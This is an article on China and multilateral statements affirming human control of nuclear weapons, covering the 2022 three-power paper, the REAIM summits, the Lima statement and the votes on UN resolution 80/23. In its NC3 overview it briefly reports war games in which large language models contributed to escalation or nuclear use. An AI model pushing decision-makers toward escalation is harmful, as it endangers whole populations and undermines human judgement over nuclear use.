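# China and multilateral statements on human control of nuclear weapons

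## Human-control statements and the forums that issue them

A human-control statement is a non-binding political text in which governments declare that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons, or over the decision to use them, whatever role artificial intelligence (AI) comes to play in their armed forces. Governments have issued several since 2022. China has affirmed the principle jointly with the United States but has stayed out of most of the group texts that contain it. President Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden affirmed it in Lima in November 2024 (the Lima statement). China was not a party to the 2022 statement by the United States, the United Kingdom and France (the three-power statement), did not endorse the 2024 Blueprint for Action on military AI, and abstained in December 2025 on UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, about AI in nuclear command systems.

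Few states, if any, openly oppose the principle of human control. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), known as the P5, are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All five have affirmed human control in some form, according to *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet that the Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group, last reviewed in July 2026. Their wording differs. The United Kingdom promised in 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its weapons, the United States keeps a human "in the loop", and Russia told the other NPT parties in 2026 that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role. Russia's affirmation is recent, as *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report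 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), still listed it among the states without a clear official stance.

### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state learns of an attack, decides on nuclear use and orders it. At its simplest, it has six steps: sensor, warning, advice, decision, order and launch. Governments define NC3 differently. Su and colleagues note that in Chinese usage the term refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the US definition covers the whole infrastructure for watching, planning, deciding and directing forces. Two governments can therefore agree on a statement about NC3 but mean different things by the term.

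The chain starts with satellites and radars, where AI can sift far more data than human analysts can and may detect a launch or an unusual movement sooner. The next link is the warning, the judgement that a signal means an attack. Here software can report a strike that is not happening or miss a real one. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko early-warning system wrongly indicated incoming US missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, treated the report as a false alarm. A machine-learning system would have little data to learn from for such a case, because there have been very few nuclear crises.

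In the third link, advice, staff describe the situation, set out options and list targets. AI could do part of each job, and large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, could draft the recommendation itself. Su and colleagues point to several studies and war games in which such models contributed to escalation or nuclear use. A head of state or a small political body then decides. The order goes out to the forces over communications that AI might help manage, and in some arsenals the weapons stay locked until crews enter the right codes. In the last link, AI could steer the weapon. The usual example is Russia's reported Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that would navigate by itself, though experts do not believe any autonomous nuclear system is in operation yet.

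In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) describes nuclear use as the end of a long process involving many interdependent systems. Shanahan, a US Air Force lieutenant general, counts more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems in the Air Force alone, fed by a far larger number of ordinary sensors and intelligence networks. The process may shrink to minutes if a state plans to launch on warning, before the incoming warheads land, while in other crises leaders may have days or weeks. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, but he considered its arrival in neighbouring systems all but certain. His main worry is that a leader could make the decision in person while relying on a picture of the situation that AI had shaped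 without the leader's knowledge.

Human-control statements differ in an important way in how much of the process of deciding on and carrying out nuclear use they cover. The three-power statement covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use (the broad wording), while the Lima statement covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (the narrow wording).

### In the loop and on the loop

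Many of these texts rely on the phrase "in the loop", which comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. A human is "in the loop" when a weapon system needs a human operator to select and authorise the target before it can attack, a definition that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012. A human is "on the loop" when the system can choose and attack targets by itself while the human supervises and can stop it. For nuclear weapons, the first arrangement means that missiles launch only on a person's order, while the second would let the system launch them unless a person intervened.

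The phrase fits the nuclear case imperfectly because it covers the firing of a weapon but not the warning and advice that come before. By the definition above, a president who has six minutes to decide and approves a recommendation that nobody in the room can check is still in the loop. A rule about who gives the order also does little to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust machine output too readily. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions of the terms and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice. Russia has objected to terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that they have no clear legal definition.

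### What a political statement binds a state to

In law, a political statement binds a state to nothing. There is no ratification and no inspection, and a government that changes its mind breaks no treaty. Vladimir Putin put this bluntly after the Shenzhen declaration of 19 November 2026, in which he, Xi and Donald Trump reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought: nobody, he told a news conference, would have to comply with its decisions, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). (AI does not appear in the declaration, as Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), which printed the full text in Greek, pointed out. It adds nothing to what Xi affirmed in Lima.)

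General Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations, even when strongly worded. Resolution 80/23 "demanded" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, according to a United Nations account of the session, but it places no legal duty on any state.

Governments nonetheless bargain over such texts word by word. Other governments, parliaments and critics can quote a public promise, and its status may later be disputed. *The nuclear order and emerging technologies* (Williams, 2024) explains that NPT parties adopted lists of disarmament steps by consensus in 2000 and 2010 but still disagree on whether those commitments are legally binding. A cautious foreign ministry therefore has reason to treat a non-binding sentence as if it might one day become binding.

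### Four forums and who holds the pen

The parties to the NPT normally hold a review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings in between. Committees divide the agenda, and the first of them handles nuclear disarmament, according to the 2026 briefing book of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). The conference president drafts the final document, and the parties adopt it by consensus, so a single objector can block it. In 2026 the president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, presented an unusually early first draft. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026) argues that this brought the parties remarkably close to agreement. Viet wrote four versions but in the end did not put the text up for adoption, as L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* reported. It was the third review conference in a row to fail.

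The need for consensus also changes a draft well before the last day. The five nuclear-weapon states together forced out passages that would have committed them to disarmament negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*. Language on AI in nuclear command systems was also removed, and InDepthNews named Russia as the only state that had opposed it in earlier drafts. However, any party may submit a working paper in its own name without anyone else's consent. The three-power statement was one such paper.

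In the P5 process, the five nuclear-weapon states have met regularly since 2009 under a rotating chair to show that they take their disarmament obligations seriously and to work on confidence-building measures. They meet alone and write their own texts, which all five must agree on. Williams describes the forum as very sensitive to politics, noting that it came to a standstill in 2018 after the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England, which Western governments blamed on Russia. Its best-known product is the joint statement of January 2022 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In the same statement, which Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear* printed in Spanish, each of the five, including China, undertook to maintain and strengthen its national measures against unauthorised or unintended use. This commitment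 is close to one on human control, but it does not mention AI. The five have never issued a formal joint declaration on human control itself, though Su and colleagues think they broadly accept it as an implicit norm.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. They are not part of the UN or any treaty. The host government and its co-hosts prepare the outcome document, and governments then decide whether to endorse it. The co-hosts in Seoul were the United Kingdom, Singapore, the Netherlands and Kenya. Nuclear weapons are a small part of the agenda. The 2026 text, published on the website of Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is an invitation to companies, universities and civil society as well as to states.

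The **First Committee of the UN General Assembly** deals with disarmament and includes all UN members. Any member can table a draft resolution, and the sponsor controls the wording, in consultation with interested states. Mexico tabled the draft that became resolution 80/23. A draft needs only a majority, first in the committee and then in the full Assembly, so it can pass over the objections of every nuclear-armed state. Its resolutions differ from NPT conference texts because a resolution's sponsor needs votes from non-nuclear states, while the president of an NPT conference needs the nuclear states not to object.

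### Signing, endorsing, abstaining

How a state stays out of a statement depends on the forum. A state signs or co-authors a text when it puts its own name to the wording, as the three powers did in 2022. Other states have no vote on such a paper, so China's absence from it shows only that three allies wrote a text among themselves. A state endorses a text when it adds its name to a document that others have drafted. News reports often confuse signing with endorsing. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024), for example, reported that China had not "signed" the Blueprint for Action, which was open for endorsement rather than signature.

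A vote is clearer evidence of a government's position, but it still needs careful interpretation. A government that abstains withholds support without opposing the text, and may do so because it agrees with only part of the resolution or wants to avoid offending a friendly state. A government that votes against a resolution may still accept some of its ideas, as the vote on resolution 80/23 shows. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research school. Three of the four opponents had written the broad wording themselves in 2022. The US delegation had objected to a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards a "global governance regime", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on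 Military Use of AI* links the US vote on 80/23 to the same outlook. Five months later the United States repeated its commitment to a human in the loop.

The abstentions illustrate the same point. Pakistan endorsed the broadly worded Blueprint but then abstained on 80/23. India also abstained, and its delegate told the First Committee in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

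A state must endorse or decline a text as a whole. In the Blueprint, the call for human control over nuclear weapons employment takes up half of one paragraph. As printed in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, that paragraph also concerns the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and the one before it singles out AI-enabled weapons, cyber operations and information operations for policy attention. A government with doubts about any of these has a reason to hold back that is unrelated to nuclear command. The 2026 NPT conference is an extreme case. Its president told Arms Control Today that a dispute over a single paragraph on Iran was "a very important reason" why the entire document failed (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026).

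China can vote against a resolution whose stated goal it publicly supports, as it did on nuclear abolition, outside the AI debate. In late October 2026 it voted against a Japanese-led resolution on the abolition of nuclear weapons, which 150 states supported, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). About three weeks later, in Shenzhen, Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*.

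The United States included a sentence on human control over nuclear use in the draft of its 2023 political declaration on military AI, but dropped it when it sought wider backing. Su and colleagues report that, in closed meetings, officials from non-nuclear states had questioned the sentence, saying it might lend legitimacy to nuclear use so long as a human gave the order.

A missing endorsement still has some value as evidence. A government that repeatedly stays out of statements, in forums with different authors and texts, sends a signal to others, and its absence counts for more when a text contains fewer unrelated clauses. The General Assembly can also show governments' positions in more detail than REAIM does. Delegations can request votes on single paragraphs, and records kept by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, list China among the states that requested votes on a 2025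 nuclear disarmament draft. Delegations can also explain their votes aloud, and a government that supports the principle but not the document can affirm the principle in its own name, as India did.

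## The 2022 three-power statement and the REAIM summits

The three-power statement of 2022 and the Seoul Blueprint of 2024 contain almost the same sentence on human control. France, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the original for the NPT review conference of August 2022. The US State Department copied it into a declaration on military AI in February 2023 but had removed it by November at the request of US partners. China had no visible part in that removal. The sentence returned in the Seoul Blueprint, which more than 60 states endorsed and China did not, but it is missing from the text of the 2026 A Coruña summit.

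### A working paper that never mentions AI

*Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) sets out how France, the United Kingdom and the United States think a responsible nuclear power behaves. The paper is dated 29 July 2022, three days before the conference opened in New York, and has eight paragraphs on three pages. Most of it concerns matters other than human control of nuclear weapons. The second paragraph covers arms control, including verifiable treaties, the ban on nuclear tests and a halt to the production of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in warheads). The fifth lists nine measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

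In several of the nine measures, the three governments describe what they say they already do. They say they don't target their weapons at any other state's territory, that their procedures give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider what to do, and that they keep the weapons safe, secure and under constant control to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations. Later texts adopted the seventh measure, in which the three promise to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ...".

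The three governments presented this promise as consistent with long-standing policy, not as a new restraint. The paper does not use the term "artificial intelligence", but the promise still applies to AI because a government that keeps people involved in every critical action cannot hand the whole process to a machine. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, read the promise together with the measure on time for leaders. In their view, both imply some self-restraint in bringing AI into nuclear command, and backup arrangements against accidental or inadvertent use.

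The adjectives "critical" and "sovereign" leave the three governments a good deal of room. The paper doesn't list the "critical" actions, so each government can decide for itself which ones qualify. "Sovereign" makes clear that the decision to use nuclear weapons remains with each government, and that the three are describing their own conduct and accepting no outside supervision of it.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine made a wider group of authors unlikely. The five nuclear-weapon states had issued a joint paper on risk reduction in December 2021 and a leaders' statement on avoiding nuclear war in January 2022. In the opening paragraph of their working paper, the three Western governments presented it as a way of carrying out the January statement. But they also called Russia's war against Ukraine unprovoked and unlawful and told Moscow to stop its "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric".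 Russia could hardly have signed that. Wan, in *The 10th review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, concludes that the invasion ended any chance of the five jointly following up their show of unity.

The paper gives no drafting history, so it is not clear whether the three states invited China to be a co-author. They wrote that they were ready to work with others on elements of risk reduction that the whole conference could endorse. The United Kingdom had gone a little further the month before. According to the Arms Control Association, its June 2022 defence AI strategy strongly encouraged the other nuclear-weapon states as a group, which includes China, to make commitments similar to its own.

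To sign the paper as it stood, China would have had to accept much more than human control. In it, the three powers call on all relevant states to join them in a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons. Analysts cited by Wan believed that such a moratorium was a red line for China at the same conference, and that negotiators removed it from the draft final document for that reason. The three powers also commit to publishing information on their nuclear budgets and modernisation plans, and encourage other states to do the same.

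At the time, China was in open dispute with two of the three powers, the United States and the United Kingdom. It told the conference that AUKUS, the pact under which they would share naval nuclear propulsion with Australia, was a "flagrant violation" of the NPT's purpose. It also attacked NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements, under which US nuclear weapons are stationed in allied countries, and warned that it "would not stand idly by" if anyone tried to copy them in the Asia-Pacific.

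The conference failed when Russia objected on the final day to passages connected with its war in Ukraine. No other state seemed ready to block the text. The human-control promise therefore still applied, as it had in July, only to the three governments that had made it.

The three governments have kept using the broad wording. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every critical step in "informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration kept "informing and executing" in its national report to the 2026 NPT conference, and France's report for the same conference refers back to the 2022 commitment. According to the Arms Control Association, which collected all of these texts, the US Congress chose narrower wording in its defence act for the 2025 fiscal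 year. The act says that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", but does not mention the steps that inform the president.

### The US declaration gains a sentence and loses it

On 16 February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, the State Department presented a political declaration on how armed forces should use AI and autonomous systems. It listed about a dozen non-binding "best practices" that Washington hoped other governments would endorse. One of the first repeated the human-control sentence from the 2022 working paper, changing only the opening from "we will maintain" to "States should maintain".

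DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*, published the day of the launch, quoted the sentence and said it called for keeping AI out of nuclear weapons employment altogether. That goes beyond the text, which requires human control and involvement. A warning system could meet that requirement if software flagged possible missile launches and officers checked them. A larger number of news outlets later made the same mistake about the Seoul summit.

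In the 2022 statement, three nuclear powers made a commitment about their own arsenals. The new opening, "States should," turned that commitment into a general rule. To endorse it, governments without nuclear weapons, many of which want to abolish them, would have to agree on how they should be used.

*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, a survey published by the American Society of International Law in October 2023, found that months after the US declaration was released, no endorsing state had yet been announced.

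The same survey quotes a harsher objection from an official of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The official called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", because it offered guidelines instead of the binding law the campaign wanted. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, wrote on the day of the launch that the United States welcomed engagement with any country interested in joining, which at least formally included China.

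Vice President Kamala Harris announced a revised version on 1 November 2023, this time with the support of about thirty other governments. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, print the new text with line-by-line comments (Steene, a Pentagon official, had worked on it). The declaration's ten measures cover subjects such as legal reviews, training, testing and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. None mentions nuclear weapons. Measure C, which asks senior officials to oversee AI in "high-consequence applications", comes closest. A government could apply that to nuclear command, but the text does not require it to.

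Most of the other edits were small. For example, governments that had promised "deliberate steps" against bias now promised "proactive steps". Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, considers the loss of the nuclear sentence far more important than any of them. He traces it to the worry about legitimising nuclear weapons that officials from non-nuclear states had also raised in closed meetings. Jenkins was more diplomatic at the launch event, saying that consultations with allies had shown that AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion" (quoted by Su and colleagues). The two explanations are compatible, and both attribute the resistance to governments that were otherwise willing to join a US initiative. By November 2024, 58 governments had endorsed the declaration without the nuclear sentence, but China had not.

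Depp did not think the declaration was the right place for the sentence anyway, because the priority was to get the nuclear-armed states to commit. He proposed taking the sentence to the P5 process, or opening the three-power statement to China and Russia. If they declined, the three Western governments could build pressure on them by promoting the statement among the other NPT parties.

### The US request of May 2024

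In early May 2024, five weeks after Depp's article, a US official publicly urged China and Russia to declare that only humans, not AI, would control nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report that Su and colleagues cite. They describe the progress that followed as limited.

Washington had asked for commitments similar to its own, which used the broad wording. China came closest to answering six months later in Lima, where Xi instead agreed to the narrow wording in a joint statement with Biden that involved no other government. Su and colleagues accept that the Lima statement affirms China's position, while leaving open how either side would put it into practice. The May appeal may have led to the statement, but ordinary preparations for a meeting between two presidents could also explain it.

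Between the appeal and Lima came the Seoul summit, where China had the broad wording in front of it and did not endorse it.

### Three summits, three texts

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM series, and each of its three summits has produced a different kind of document.

| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome document | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
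| Endorsing governments | 57 | More than 60 | 35 on the day, 45 later |
| Nuclear clause | Not among the texts with one that Su and colleagues list | Yes, in the broad wording | No |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |

China joined the Call to Action at the summit in The Hague, as did every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited. Notable states that did not join included Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa. The Call to Action required little. Its supporters promised to continue an inclusive global dialogue on military AI, and invited states to draw up national frameworks and strategies for it. Su and colleagues list the three-power paper, the US declaration and the Seoul Blueprint as the state-led texts that deal directly with AI in nuclear weapons.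 They class the Call to Action as a general text on military AI.

Two documents were on offer in The Hague in the same week, and China endorsed the one that dealt with military AI in general terms. At that point, only the United States publicly backed the other, its own draft containing the sentence on nuclear weapons.

Some later reporting misstates China's record at REAIM. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters story from February 2026, says that around 60 nations "excluding China" endorsed a blueprint at the two earlier summits. That is correct for Seoul, but China did endorse the document at The Hague, as the American Society of International Law's survey and RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) confirm. Since China endorsed the first document and then abstained twice, it cannot have objected from the start to everything the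 series produced.

### What the Seoul Blueprint asked for

Nearly 100 countries took part in the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, according to AFP. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported that the organisers again left out Russia because of the war in Ukraine. China sent a delegation.

The Blueprint extends well beyond nuclear weapons and deals with routine work for a defence ministry. Its three parts cover the effect of AI on international peace and security, its responsible use by armed forces, and its future governance. RSIS (2025) identified human control over nuclear use, legal reviews of new weapons, and data governance as three points that might shape later rules. The Blueprint also refers to the UN Charter and urges governments to establish national strategies, standards and laws for military AI. The applications it lists as deserving particular attention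 include electronic warfare and the decision-support systems that commanders use in combat.

The REAIM nuclear clause repeats the broad wording of 2022 with two changes. It replaces "States should" with the statement that it is "especially crucial" to maintain human control, without specifying who must maintain it. It also adds that this is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons".

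The second change seems to answer the objection that had blocked the sentence a year earlier. A government that feared legitimising nuclear weapons could now point to the words about abolishing them. If that was the intention, it worked rather well. More than 60 states endorsed the Blueprint, including four nuclear-armed states (France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The other five nuclear-armed states, China, India, Israel, North Korea and Russia, did not.

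Pakistan's support shows that the wording could attract a nuclear-armed state that is outside the Western alliance and has close ties to Beijing. According to the Arms Control Association, Pakistan later told the UN that it supported human control over decisions on nuclear use and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle.

### What the headlines made of China's absence

The list of endorsers shows that China did not endorse the Blueprint, but not which of its many paragraphs China objected to. Some news outlets immediately took the issue to be nuclear weapons. Computing's headline, *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*, presented the whole summit as a nuclear agreement, and other reports went further, saying China had refused to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons. GZERO Media likewise described the Blueprint as an agreement to keep nuclear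 weapons solely under human control.

The Blueprint was a non-binding document on military AI as a whole. Its one clause on nuclear weapons stressed the importance of human control and involvement but did not prohibit anything, and it was compatible with considerable use of AI in the systems that watch for attacks and advise leaders. A state that did not endorse the Blueprint was therefore not claiming a right to automate its nuclear arsenal.

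By focusing on China, the headlines also made it look more isolated than it was. *International Guidelines for Military AI*, a newsletter item based on Reuters reporting, reported that about 30 other countries that had sent representatives to Seoul did not sign either.

Still, it was reasonable in September 2024 to wonder whether China declined to endorse the text because of its broad nuclear clause. China was the most powerful state at the summit to decline, it had endorsed the previous summit's text, and the clause was one of the clearest differences between the two documents. Experts told GZERO Media that Beijing had said little directly about AI and nuclear weapons by then. The Lima statement two months later made it much harder to argue that China rejected human control over nuclear use as such, but it did not settle whether China objected to the broader wording.

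### A Coruña drops the clause

The organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). In the meantime, the Global Commission on REAIM, an independent commission set up by the first summit, published its recommendations. One of the five main ones went further than any government had at the summits, calling for a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

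The outcome document of the A Coruña summit on 4 and 5 February, REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, does not mention nuclear weapons in any of its 28 paragraphs. It takes note of the commission's report and praises its emphasis on responsible design and oversight, but does not mention the proposed agreement. It also lists recent UN resolutions on military AI but omits resolution 80/23, on nuclear command, which the General Assembly had adopted two months earlier.

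Governments could still choose to apply some of the paragraphs to nuclear command systems. They call for AI that supports decisions to "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and for people who operate military AI, and their commanders, to be trained in its limits. They also suggest that states could consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis, to reduce the risk of unintended escalation. The document mentions the possibility that artificial general intelligence, or something beyond it, could arrive faster than methods for checking such systems. But nothing in it replaces the lost clause, because it makes the amount of human involvement depend on the context and has no special rule for nuclear weapons.

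The A Coruña document builds on the Seoul Blueprint and calls for steps to put the Blueprint's principles into practice. A government that endorsed the new document therefore gave some indirect support to the Blueprint, including its clause on nuclear weapons, without having to restate that clause.

Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration on the day, according to Reuters. RSIS put the number at 40 later that month, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 names, including France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom but not China or the United States. It is the first REAIM outcome document that neither China nor the United States has endorsed.

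RSIS finds the missing clause unsurprising, arguing that nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals, and cites their votes on resolution 80/23 as further evidence. This can only be part of the explanation. France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States had all endorsed the clause in Seoul, and three of the four also endorsed the A Coruña text. The United States repeated its own promise in the broad form only three months after the summit. These states' dislike of the proposed treaty is easy to understand, but they had already accepted the milder clause. Some non-nuclear states had been uneasy about the clause in 2023 and may have been glad to see it go.

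The A Coruña summit is close to a natural test of whether the nuclear clause had been the obstacle for China. China did not endorse the A Coruña document even though the clause had been removed. If the clause had been its only objection in Seoul, one would have expected it to endorse the new text. However, other factors complicate the comparison. The new text refers approvingly to the Blueprint, so endorsing it would have meant some acceptance of a document China had declined in 2024. The politics had also changed. RSIS describes relations between China and the United States as deteriorating, and with Washington staying out, Beijing risked little diplomatically by doing the same.

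China has been more accommodating on the same subject at the UN. In December 2025 the Netherlands and South Korea, the two founders of REAIM, sponsored a General Assembly resolution on military AI in general (resolution 80/58). It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, while China neither opposed it nor abstained, according to the voting record given by Bruun and colleagues. Two months later in A Coruña, China withheld its support from a REAIM text that welcomed the same line of work.

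The A Coruña meeting ended without a host for a fourth summit. RSIS doubts that another outcome document would achieve much and suggests that any future meeting focus on practical limits on military use of AI.

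## The UN General Assembly vote on AI in nuclear command systems

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which calls for human control of nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the other six voted against it, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, which had issued the 2022 statement. China was the only member of the P5 that did not oppose the resolution.

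### Mexico's draft

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025. The United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the library record of the draft, lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the first co-sponsors. Ten more states joined them: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Indonesia and Ireland. None of the sponsors has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO.

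Mexico tried to make the text easy to accept. Its delegate told the First Committee on 30 October that the draft had no budgetary implications and proposed no new mechanism or process (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025, automatic transcript). Switzerland later praised Mexico for making the text more focused and balanced during the consultations. Egypt's delegate regretted that the draft had given up much of its ambition on disarmament and that the nuclear-weapon states had still "elected to turn their back" (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). Egypt and Zimbabwe both voted for the draft but said the risks were real and not merely "possible", the word in its title.

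### The four operative paragraphs

The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), opens with nine paragraphs expressing concern that AI could distort the information leaders use to make decisions and leave them less time to decide, and that its errors could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised nuclear use. Two of these paragraphs cite earlier pledges, and neither mentions Russia. One quotes the Lima statement's narrow wording and urges other governments to make similar declarations. The other quotes the broad wording but attributes it only to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States was also a co-author in 2022.

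Paragraph 1 "demands" that humans keep control and oversight over NC3 systems, including those that integrate AI, for as long as nuclear weapons exist. This goes well beyond the Lima statement. The paragraph also lacks the adjectives "critical" and "sovereign", which gave the three Western powers latitude in 2022, and it adds "oversight" without defining it or specifying who should exercise it. RSIS lists the meaning of both terms among the questions governments still have to answer.

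Paragraph 2 applies only to the nuclear-weapon states. It urges those that have not yet done so to adopt and publish national policies and doctrines giving assurances that NC3 systems containing AI will stay under human control and oversight and will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The policies should also put these assurances into practice. The same states are asked to inform relevant forums about their measures, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security. To meet this request in full, China would have had to publish a doctrine on how its command systems use AI, which is much more than the one sentence it agreed to in Lima.

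Paragraph 3 stresses the urgent need for common understandings, confidence-building measures and other steps to keep humans in control. It leaves this work to existing disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and regional forums. The 2026 NPT review conference was an obvious place for it, but negotiators there removed the language on AI in nuclear command from the draft.

Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. Governments may submit a new draft under this agenda item but are not obliged to. RSIS nevertheless considers this lasting place for discussion one of the resolution's main achievements, since the Assembly could not realistically impose direct limits on the nuclear-armed states.

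### The votes in committee and in the Assembly

The First Committee voted on the draft on 31 October 2025, a month before the full Assembly did. The Arms Control Association dates the committee vote to 6 November, but by 3 November delegations were already explaining how they had voted. The draft passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

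Delegations also voted separately on two paragraphs. The first was an introductory paragraph on the technical weaknesses of AI, such as malfunction, intrusion and hallucination (plausible but false output). Delegations kept it by 94 votes to 8, with 47 abstentions. Switzerland abstained because the wording seemed to confuse general digital risks with risks specific to AI, and might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

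The second was paragraph 4, which passed by 101 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. This paragraph makes no claim about AI and asks nothing of the nuclear-armed states, so governments that voted against it did not want the Assembly to take up the subject again, or at least not so soon. That week, the US delegation asked that sponsors bring back their annual nuclear resolutions only every two or three years, citing the repetition of contentious votes.

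A draft can pass without a vote if no delegation asks for one. Reaching Critical Will lists France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as having requested votes on Mexico's text. If the list is complete, China was the only P5 member that did not ask for a vote. However, the list omits a vote request that the chair attributed to Australia on another disarmament draft, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025).

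The table gives each nuclear-armed state's vote in the full Assembly and the main reason reported for it. It also shows the vote on resolution 80/58, the broader text on military AI that the Assembly adopted the same day.

| State | 80/23, AI in NC3 | 80/58, military AI | Reason on 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-weapon states, according to RSIS |
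| France | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Text ignores AI's benefits for NC3 |
| India | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained | Concepts unsettled; AI might improve NC3 |
| Israel | Against | Against | No explanation listed |
| North Korea | Against | Against | No explanation listed |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained | Other risks left out; national practices differ |
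| Russia | Against | Against | Premature; a matter mainly for nuclear-armed states |
| United Kingdom | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Same as France |
| United States | Against | Against | Same as France |

### Russia, India and Pakistan

Russia spoke against the draft before the committee voted and urged other delegations to oppose it. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate argued that the nuclear uses of AI should not be separated from the wider question of strategic stability, and that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in any discussion because the issues are extremely sensitive. The delegate also called the draft premature, saying that governments still had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be open to many interpretations.

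The point about definitions is partly valid, because paragraph 1 demands human control while paragraph 3 calls for governments to work out common understandings afterwards. But Russia's argument leaves non-nuclear states little to do, even though a nuclear war could kill their citizens.

India, too, complained that some concepts lacked a common interpretation, but it abstained. Its delegate accepted that AI in NC3 raised questions and said that humans would make any decision to use India's nuclear weapons. The delegate also argued that AI might improve NC3 and that governments should not stigmatise a whole technology, according to the United Nations transcript. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, because political leaders control the weapons so closely.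 India therefore had little to lose by keeping its options open.

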